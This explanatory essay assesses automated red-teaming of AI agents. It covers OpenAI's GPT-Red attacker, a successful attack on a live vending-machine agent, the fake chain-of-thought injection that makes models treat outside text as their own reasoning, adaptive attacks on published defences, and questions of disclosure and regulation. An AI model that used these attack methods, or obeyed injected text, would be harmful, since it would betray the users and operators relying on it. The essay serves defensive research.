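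A criminal with an attack like this wouldn't need to design a new one for each target. However, the approaches that worked best against agents using ordinary tools mostly differed from those that worked best against coding agents or agents operating a computer screen, so a developer who tests only one type of agent could miss weaknesses in the others.

### From a simulation to a live system

OpenAI's test on a live system used a vending machine in its own office. Andon Labs made the machine's agent, which talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, changes prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated agent that closely mirrored the real one, sending attacks and watching which tools the simulated agent used.

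GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI says it disclosed the weaknesses and that tests of new safeguards were under way.

This shows that an attack can carry over from a good simulation to a working product, but it provides little information about how often that happens. All three goals involved the same agent, so one weakness may have been enough to achieve them all. Even in three independent tests, an attacker with only a 37% chance of success in each would succeed in all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

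Whether the results carry over also depends on how much a real attacker can practice. A criminal can buy a copy of a widely sold product and experiment on it in private. An outsider attacking one company's purchasing agent would have to guess its instructions, tools and approval rules, or test attacks on the real agent and risk discovery. The vending-machine test is therefore more relevant to widely sold products and to insiders than to outsiders attacking a private system.

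Simulations may also be easier to attack than real products. In the competition, 4.8% of attempts on agents using ordinary tools succeeded, compared with 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, while language models simulated some of the tools in the ordinary-tool scenarios. They think this realism may partly explain the lower rate on coding agents, perhaps because models had seen similar transcripts in their safety training. But coding is a different kind of work, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to realism.

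Competition entrants also had information that an outsider would usually lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could respond to the agent over several turns might do better.

Most of this evidence concerns the model, not the safety pipeline around it. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off the classifiers and filters that some of them normally run alongside their models. OpenAI also left out its system-level protections when it tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios. The vending-machine attack, by contrast, had to get past whatever protections the real machine had.

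The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week public bug bounty in which people use indirect prompt injections against production agent harnesses. A harness is the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools. Gray Swan is organizing the bounty, and Reflection is one of several AI developers sponsoring it. The results should be a better guide to what people can do against finished products than those of the earlier competition, which used simulated tasks.

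### Human attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI also tested whether training against a machine's attacks protects a model from human attackers. It kept the competition's human-written attacks out of GPT-5.6's training, then replayed them on the model. None worked. The grader recorded one success, but a human check found this was a mistake.

The result suggests that GPT-5.6 can resist attacks in a style it did not train on. But people had written these attacks for older models and couldn't adjust them to GPT-5.6. The competition also switched off reasoning in most of its models, whereas OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 at a high reasoning setting. An attack that relies on a model answering without reasoning might fail because of the higher setting alone.

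The perfect score would probably not hold in a new round of human attacks, because attackers who get several tries still sometimes succeed. A few of GPT-Red's new attacks in the same scenarios worked on GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol had about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in Gray Swan's 15-attempt test.

Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily bypass older defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%. A better test of GPT-5.6 would be to give the competition's most successful entrants as much time to attack it as they had with the earlier models.

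### A weakness that people and a machine both found

The clearest sign that GPT-Red finds the same weaknesses people do is the fake chain-of-thought attack, in which a model treats outside text as its own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the human-written version of this attack in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* and explain why it works.

A language model receives everything as one stream of text. Software adds labels to mark which parts come from the user, which come from a web page or other tool, and which are the model's own earlier reasoning. The labels are supposed to determine how much authority each part has. A model tends to act on its own reasoning without rechecking it, since reasoning would be of little use otherwise.

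Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all the attacks in standard safety tests. With fake reasoning added, more than 80% of harmful requests succeeded on three of the models, and 17% to 52% succeeded on three versions of GPT-5. They then tried to make agents upload a private file after reading a hostile web page. Ordinary prompt injections worked 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. Attacks with fake reasoning worked 56% to 70% of the time.

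The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when Ye and colleagues reworded the fake reasoning to keep its argument but not the model's usual style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models apparently identified their own reasoning by its style and relied much less on the label.

To check this, they trained a simple classifier to predict a piece of text's label from a model's activations. In training, they put the same passages of ordinary web text under each label, so the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on the model. On conversations it hadn't seen, across four openly available models, the classifier gave text that sounded like a user but had a tool label a 76% to 88% probability of being user text. The probability for the correct label never exceeded 20%.

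The classifier's measurements also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the success rate was 2% in the group where the hostile command registered least as user text and 70% in the group where it registered most. This supports the theory that models give text authority because of how it reads. The internal measurements cover only models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the theory may be incomplete for larger ones.

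If the explanation is right, both people and machines should find this weakness, because it comes from how models learn to tell sources apart and not from an accident in one model. The competition results are consistent with this. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the entrants' attempts, and it was among the more successful strategies against GPT, Claude and openly available models. Its lead was small, though. It succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 4.1% and 4.0% for the next two strategies, which relied on familiar kinds of pressure and persuasion.

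It is less clear who found the weakness first. Ye and colleagues say they developed their attack in late 2025 for OpenAI's red-teaming contest, which they won, but they may have developed it slightly earlier. The entries were probably complete by 27 August 2025, when the Munich research centre MCML announced in *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* that one of its teams had finished among the top 20. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by fellow prizewinner ndurner, confirms that Charles Ye and his teammate presented the attack at the closing symposium. Their paper followed in March 2026.

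OpenAI published its account of GPT-Red on 15 July 2026 but didn't say when the discovery was made. In the blog post, OpenAI describes GPT-Red's predecessors as the work of the previous six months, which would put the discovery in 2026, after the contest. In its paper, OpenAI calls the work of Ye and colleagues concurrent, which fits their March 2026 paper better than their contest entry.

The order matters because GPT-Red is built on a language model, which learns from public text. OpenAI describes the attack as "independently novel" at the time of discovery, and the early attackers may well have reached it by trial and error. But outsiders can't rule out that the underlying model had already been trained on text describing it. Some of the competition's entrants may also have learned of it from the earlier contest. The two discoveries are good evidence that a trained attacker can find weaknesses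 that matter to people, but we can't tell from one shared weakness how often this happens.

Attacks can also transfer from machines to people, as happened when Go players learned the attack on KataGo. A person who couldn't have invented an attack may still be able to use it once somebody describes it.

Newer models, including GPT-5.6, mostly resist the original attack. Ye and colleagues think these models have learned to treat text that sounds like reasoning as suspect, but not to identify its true source. If so, a person might still succeed by finding another way to make outside text seem trustworthy, and a developer who trains a model on GPT-Red's examples may fix one version of a weakness but leave related versions for people to find.

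### Attacks on products in use

Researchers have repeatedly shown that prompt injections work on products the public uses. Dziemian and colleagues cite demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT's memory in 2024, and against OpenAI's Operator agent and the coding agent Devin in 2025. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Nassi and colleagues, in which an emailed invitation let an attacker locate a target, steal data and turn on a boiler.

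Like GPT-Red's indirect injections, these attacks broke the rule that content from an outsider has no authority to direct the agent. At this general level, the weaknesses that self-play finds clearly exist in real products. But OpenAI designed GPT-Red's training around this rule, which makes the overlap less impressive. A stronger test would be whether GPT-Red independently found the specific ways these products failed.

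The demonstrations also came from researchers, so they show that a criminal could have used the weaknesses, but not that any did. A criminal has no reason to use a sophisticated attack if a simple one works, and the competition suggests that simple ones often do. Criminals may therefore be least likely to need the trained attacker's most inventive finds.

No published study seems to have compared the weaknesses found by self-play with a record of attacks by criminals, so it remains unproven that these weaknesses carry over to human attackers. Such a study would need to measure both coverage, the share of criminal techniques that self-play also found, and relevance, the share of self-play's finds that criminals use. Suppose criminals use 100 techniques, self-play finds 1,000, and 60 appear on both lists. Coverage is 60% and relevance is 6%. Coverage matters more to a developer who wants to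 prevent attacks, because low relevance mainly means that some of the repair work was unnecessary.

Both figures would be hard to measure. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red and most of its attacks private. AI developers have some records of real attacks, since OpenAI mentions using attacks on live products to help train earlier defences. But those records will miss many successful attacks if criminals hide them as the competition's entrants had to, because a victim who sees a normal reply has no reason to report an attack. Researchers would also need to know when self-play found each weakness. If a technique appeared in criminal attacks first and the self-play attacker learned it from public accounts, it should not count as a prediction.

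## Does finding a weakness first keep the defender ahead?

A developer that finds a weakness before attackers do has a head start. This helps little if attackers can easily find another weakness, or if they would never have found the repaired one. Even a model that resists almost every attack may fail against someone who can keep trying.

### Low failure rates and repeated attempts

About 3.8% of GPT-Red's indirect injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.05% of its direct ones did. If attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one success rises like this:

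| Attempts | 3.8% per attempt | 0.05% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 32% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 39% |

An attacker needs 18 attempts for an even chance of success at the higher rate and about 1,400 at the lower rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* similarly points out that a 3.8% rate allows many successes over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

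But an average can hide large differences between scenarios. If 3.8% of scenarios fail every time and the rest never fail, the average is still 3.8%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has still broken only 3.8% of the scenarios. Whenever some scenarios are weaker than others, repetition breaks fewer scenarios than the table predicts, because many of the later successes come in scenarios the attacker has already broken.

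Real results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of an Anthropic model with up to 100 attempts. The table compares the results with two simple mathematical models. In one, every scenario is equally vulnerable. In the other, attacks never succeed in 39% of scenarios, and each attempt in the rest succeeds 7.7% of the time.

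| Attempts | Measured success | All scenarios equally weak | 61% of scenarios weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 61% |

The first two measurements determine the numbers in the last column, so only the bottom row tests the second model. The model's prediction there is close to the measurement, although real scenarios surely vary more gradually than the model assumes. A company with one purchasing agent should therefore find out whether its agent is among the weak ones. If it is, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed, even though the average for all agents is 63%.

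The average success rate is more useful when one attack reaches many victims. An attacker who puts hostile text on a popular web page doesn't need to try the same agent twice, because every agent that reads the page is a new attempt. If 10,000 different agents read it and the average success rate is 3.8%, the attacker can expect about 380 successes, even if some agents are much more vulnerable than others. Banning accounts doesn't help much here, since the attacker may not have an account.

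OpenAI divided successful attacks by total queries to the defender, which gives about one success for every 27 queries. GPT-Red's attempts weren't independent, because it learned from its earlier queries, so a criminal who gets no feedback may do worse than the 3.8% suggests. TechRepublic also points out that these percentages describe OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

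### What a perfect score can prove

If an attack never works in N independent trials, its true success rate may still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no successes in 3,000 trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 trials without a success.

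The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If we treat each scenario as one independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/129, or 2.3%. That is an excellent result, but it doesn't rule out a browser agent that fails once in 50 scenarios.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so no number of trials can bound the success rate of a kind of attack the tester never tried. Suppose a tester's 3,000 attacks are rewordings of 30 ideas. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. An attacker with mode collapse therefore makes a defender look safer than it is.

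### Published defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* shows how misleading a fixed test can be. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their methods to each defence and checked by hand that the successful attacks hadn't merely fooled the scoring.

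| Type of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Above 95% |
| Training on a fixed collection of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors that look for hostile text | 71% on one, above 90% on the other three |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 76% on one, or 95% when the attacker knew its design; the other failed in every case |

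One defence in the second row had let through only 2% of attacks in a standard fixed test, but adaptive attacks on the same kinds of task succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them, but none of the 12 withstood the attacks.

People also did better than the automated methods. More than 500 people competed to break some of the defences. Collectively, they got past the defence in every selected scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares a crowd with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search.

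The paper has mixed implications for self-play. It draws on earlier research into image-recognition models, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Training worked only when it kept generating new attacks against the current model, and even then only against the kinds of attack it had used. Self-play generates attacks in this way, so it avoids the main fault of the defences in the second row. But Data Sentinel, one of the hidden checks, failed even though it had also trained with a minimax objective, which means learning to resist the attacks that work best against it.

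The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost. A defence that fails this test might still be too expensive for most criminals to beat. For a developer trying to stay ahead, the cost of finding the next attack may matter more than whether one exists.

### Outside tests of models trained with self-play

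GPT-5.6 is the best test of whether self-play does better, because OpenAI trained it on attacks from the finished version of GPT-Red. The most useful outside figures come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer.

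Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results in which an attack succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5. With only 28 scenarios, a difference this small means very little. The comparison suggests that the final, much larger training run added little protection against these attacks. It doesn't show that self-play has no effect, because GPT-5.5 had probably also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

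The three GPT-5.6 models also rank differently depending on who attacks them.

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, per attempt | Outside benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna resisted GPT-Red best but did worst on the outside benchmark, so a buyer could not have relied on the GPT-Red results to choose the model that best resisted outside attacks. The smaller models may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack without learning as much about hostile text in general. Differences between the two tests could also explain part of the reversal.

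For Sol itself, the outside results support OpenAI's figure. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time on the benchmark, close to the 3.77% that OpenAI measured with GPT-Red. (If every scenario were equally weak, 3.1% per attempt would lead to 38% within 15 attempts instead of 20.0%, so Sol's failures must also be concentrated in certain scenarios.)

The figures come from Anthropic's own report on Opus 5, and Opus 5 came first with 2.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it doesn't seem to have treated Sol unfairly, since the Gray Swan test that OpenAI reported gave Sol a worse score, 27.0%. GPT-6 Astra did much better in that test, although OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the improvement came from self-play. Opus 5's lead suggests that GPT-Red's training is not the only way to make a model robust, and may not be the best.

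Tests of earlier OpenAI models are less informative, because it is unclear how much those models had trained on GPT-Red's predecessors. On Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 27.2% of the time, the third-lowest rate of five models, between 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. VentureBeat reports a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could use several turns.

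The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 remain the strongest evidence that attackers can catch up with defenders on jailbreaks. The Institute found universal jailbreaks that let the model complete long cybersecurity tasks, apparently without making it less capable. A criminal without the Institute's special access would probably need longer to find them.

Together, the outside tests show no clear advantage for models trained by self-play. But they include no version of GPT-5.6 without this training, so they don't show that self-play failed.

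### Would somebody else have found it?

If nobody else would ever have found a weakness, repairing it prevents no attacks. The benefit of repairing one weakness is roughly

r × s × h

where r is the chance that a hostile person would otherwise have found it while the model was in use, h is the harm that person would have done, and s is the share of that harm that the repair prevents. If the repair leaves close variants open, s may be small.

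Studies of software flaws give some idea of r. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had acquired or developed for flaws the software's makers didn't yet know about. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that a second person or group independently discovers 15% to 20% of them within a year.

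The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret collection with public disclosures, so they would have missed any flaw that a second group found and also kept secret. Herr and colleagues used records of reported bugs in popular products, where many people were looking for bugs and some could earn a reward. If a developer repaired 100 weaknesses and these rates applied, someone else would have found 6 to 20 of them within a year.

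There is no comparable yearly rate for language models, but two newer pieces of evidence suggest that it could be higher. The fake chain-of-thought attack was discovered independently at least twice within about a year. In the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, people broke every scenario in the selected set, including every one that the automated search had broken. They may have used different weaknesses, and they were competing for a prize, so criminals might not rediscover everything a machine finds.

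The comparison with software is also limited because a weakness in a model has no clear boundary. A software flaw is usually a specific mistake in the code, so two people can agree on whether they found the same one. With a model, the chance of rediscovery depends on how broadly "the same weakness" is defined. Almost nobody will rediscover the exact text of an attack, but somebody will almost certainly rediscover a general failure, such as trusting text that claims high authority.

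Attackers who use language models may also think more alike than human researchers do. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and criminals who use similar models might arrive at similar attacks. This would raise r and make it more valuable for the developer to search first. But a model may be in service for only months, which would leave attackers less time to rediscover a weakness than they have with software that stays in use for years.

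Attackers can study a published software patch to find the flaw it fixes, then use that flaw against customers who haven't installed the patch. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can repair it for everybody at once and reveal much less about the flaw. It can't do this after releasing the model's weights, because other people hold copies.

How much a repair helps also depends on how many weaknesses are left. Suppose an attacker has a 5.7% chance of finding each weakness in a year, independently of the others, and the developer repairs ten. If the system starts with 20 weaknesses, the repairs reduce the attacker's chance of finding at least one from 69% to 44%. If it starts with 200, the chance stays above 99.9%. The Institute found new jailbreaks in every round and expects to find more, which looks like the case with 200 weaknesses. GPT-Red's direct injections now rarely work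 on GPT-5.6, which looks more like the case with 20, at least for the kinds of attack that GPT-Red can produce.

### The risk of building a strong attacker

A developer that trains an attacker to find weaknesses also creates a tool for exploiting them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, writes that OpenAI considers GPT-Red too dangerous to let anyone else near it. OpenAI says, more mildly, that it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that hostile people can't use the malicious skills it trained into GPT-Red.

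OpenAI found that people can easily steer GPT-Red with a few examples or general advice about strategy. This makes the model useful, but it also makes a leak more dangerous, because a thief wouldn't need to retrain it for each new target. GPT-5.6 has learned to resist many of its attacks, but older models haven't, and products that still run on them would be the easiest targets. A leak could therefore do more harm to other companies' customers than to users of OpenAI's latest model.

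Criminals can still get trained attacker models even if GPT-Red stays private. PISmith and RL-Hammer are already published, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an effective attacker with only 14 billion parameters. Secrecy protects only the extra skill GPT-Red gained from OpenAI's enormous training run, which few criminals could afford to reproduce. That skill seems substantial, since GPT-Red did better than an ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools.

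But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking OpenAI's results and smaller developers from using GPT-Red to test their own agents. By contrast, *The Attacker Moves Second* publishes its attack methods, on the grounds that developers would otherwise keep deploying defences that only look robust. Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao worked on both projects. The two decisions are compatible, because a paper on breaking research defences is less useful to a criminal than a finished attacker that works on commercial products.

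OpenAI could reduce the downsides without releasing GPT-Red. For example, it could let government institutes run GPT-Red on OpenAI's servers, or test the agents of other companies that ask for it. Outsiders could then check the results without having the weights. A user with supervised access might still save the successful attacks, but that would be a much smaller loss than a stolen model. The benefits of building GPT-Red probably outweigh the risks as long as OpenAI can keep it secure, though outsiders have little information to judge that.

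### Fixing, retesting and disclosing

Finding a weakness doesn't protect anyone until the developer fixes it. When testers report a jailbreak in GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests again. OpenAI says it dealt with all the findings from its four private testing organizations before launch, but it says only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks the Institute found.

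A good retest includes more than the original attack. Suppose the purchasing agent's company responds to the two $450 chair orders by adding up each employee's orders for the day, so the same two orders would now trigger an approval. A tester should also try one order on Monday and another on Tuesday, or two orders from different employees. The tester should then let the attacker adapt to the new rule, and check that employees can still buy ordinary supplies without unnecessary approvals.

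The developer may also have to tell other people about the weakness. In software, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing the details. With an AI agent, it may be less obvious whom to tell. Andon Labs made the vending-machine agent that GPT-Red attacked, but another company may have supplied the model inside it. Andon Labs would then be responsible for fixing a weakness in the agent's permissions, and the model's supplier for fixing a tendency to trust false claims of authority.

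A weakness shared by many models is harder to disclose. If four of five affected developers repair it quickly, publishing the details still exposes the fifth developer's customers. Joint testing can help by giving several developers the same information at once. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes, so these organizations were already working together on the competition's results.

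### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act makes some adversarial testing compulsory. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose fines.

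Article 55 doesn't require providers to use self-play, so they could use human testers, a trained attacker or both. The required testing is also narrower than what a careful developer would do, because it concerns the model and systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to things like public health or safety. A purchasing agent that overspends by $400 is unlikely to qualify, and the company that deploys the agent isn't normally the model's provider.

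The duty to protect a model against cyberattack may not cover an attacker model like GPT-Red, since the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. This gap matters if a stolen attacker model could do more damage than a stolen ordinary model.

The reporting duty also applies only after a serious incident. If a provider's own attacker finds a flaw that competitors' models share, and nobody has yet used it to cause harm, Article 55 doesn't require the provider to warn those competitors.
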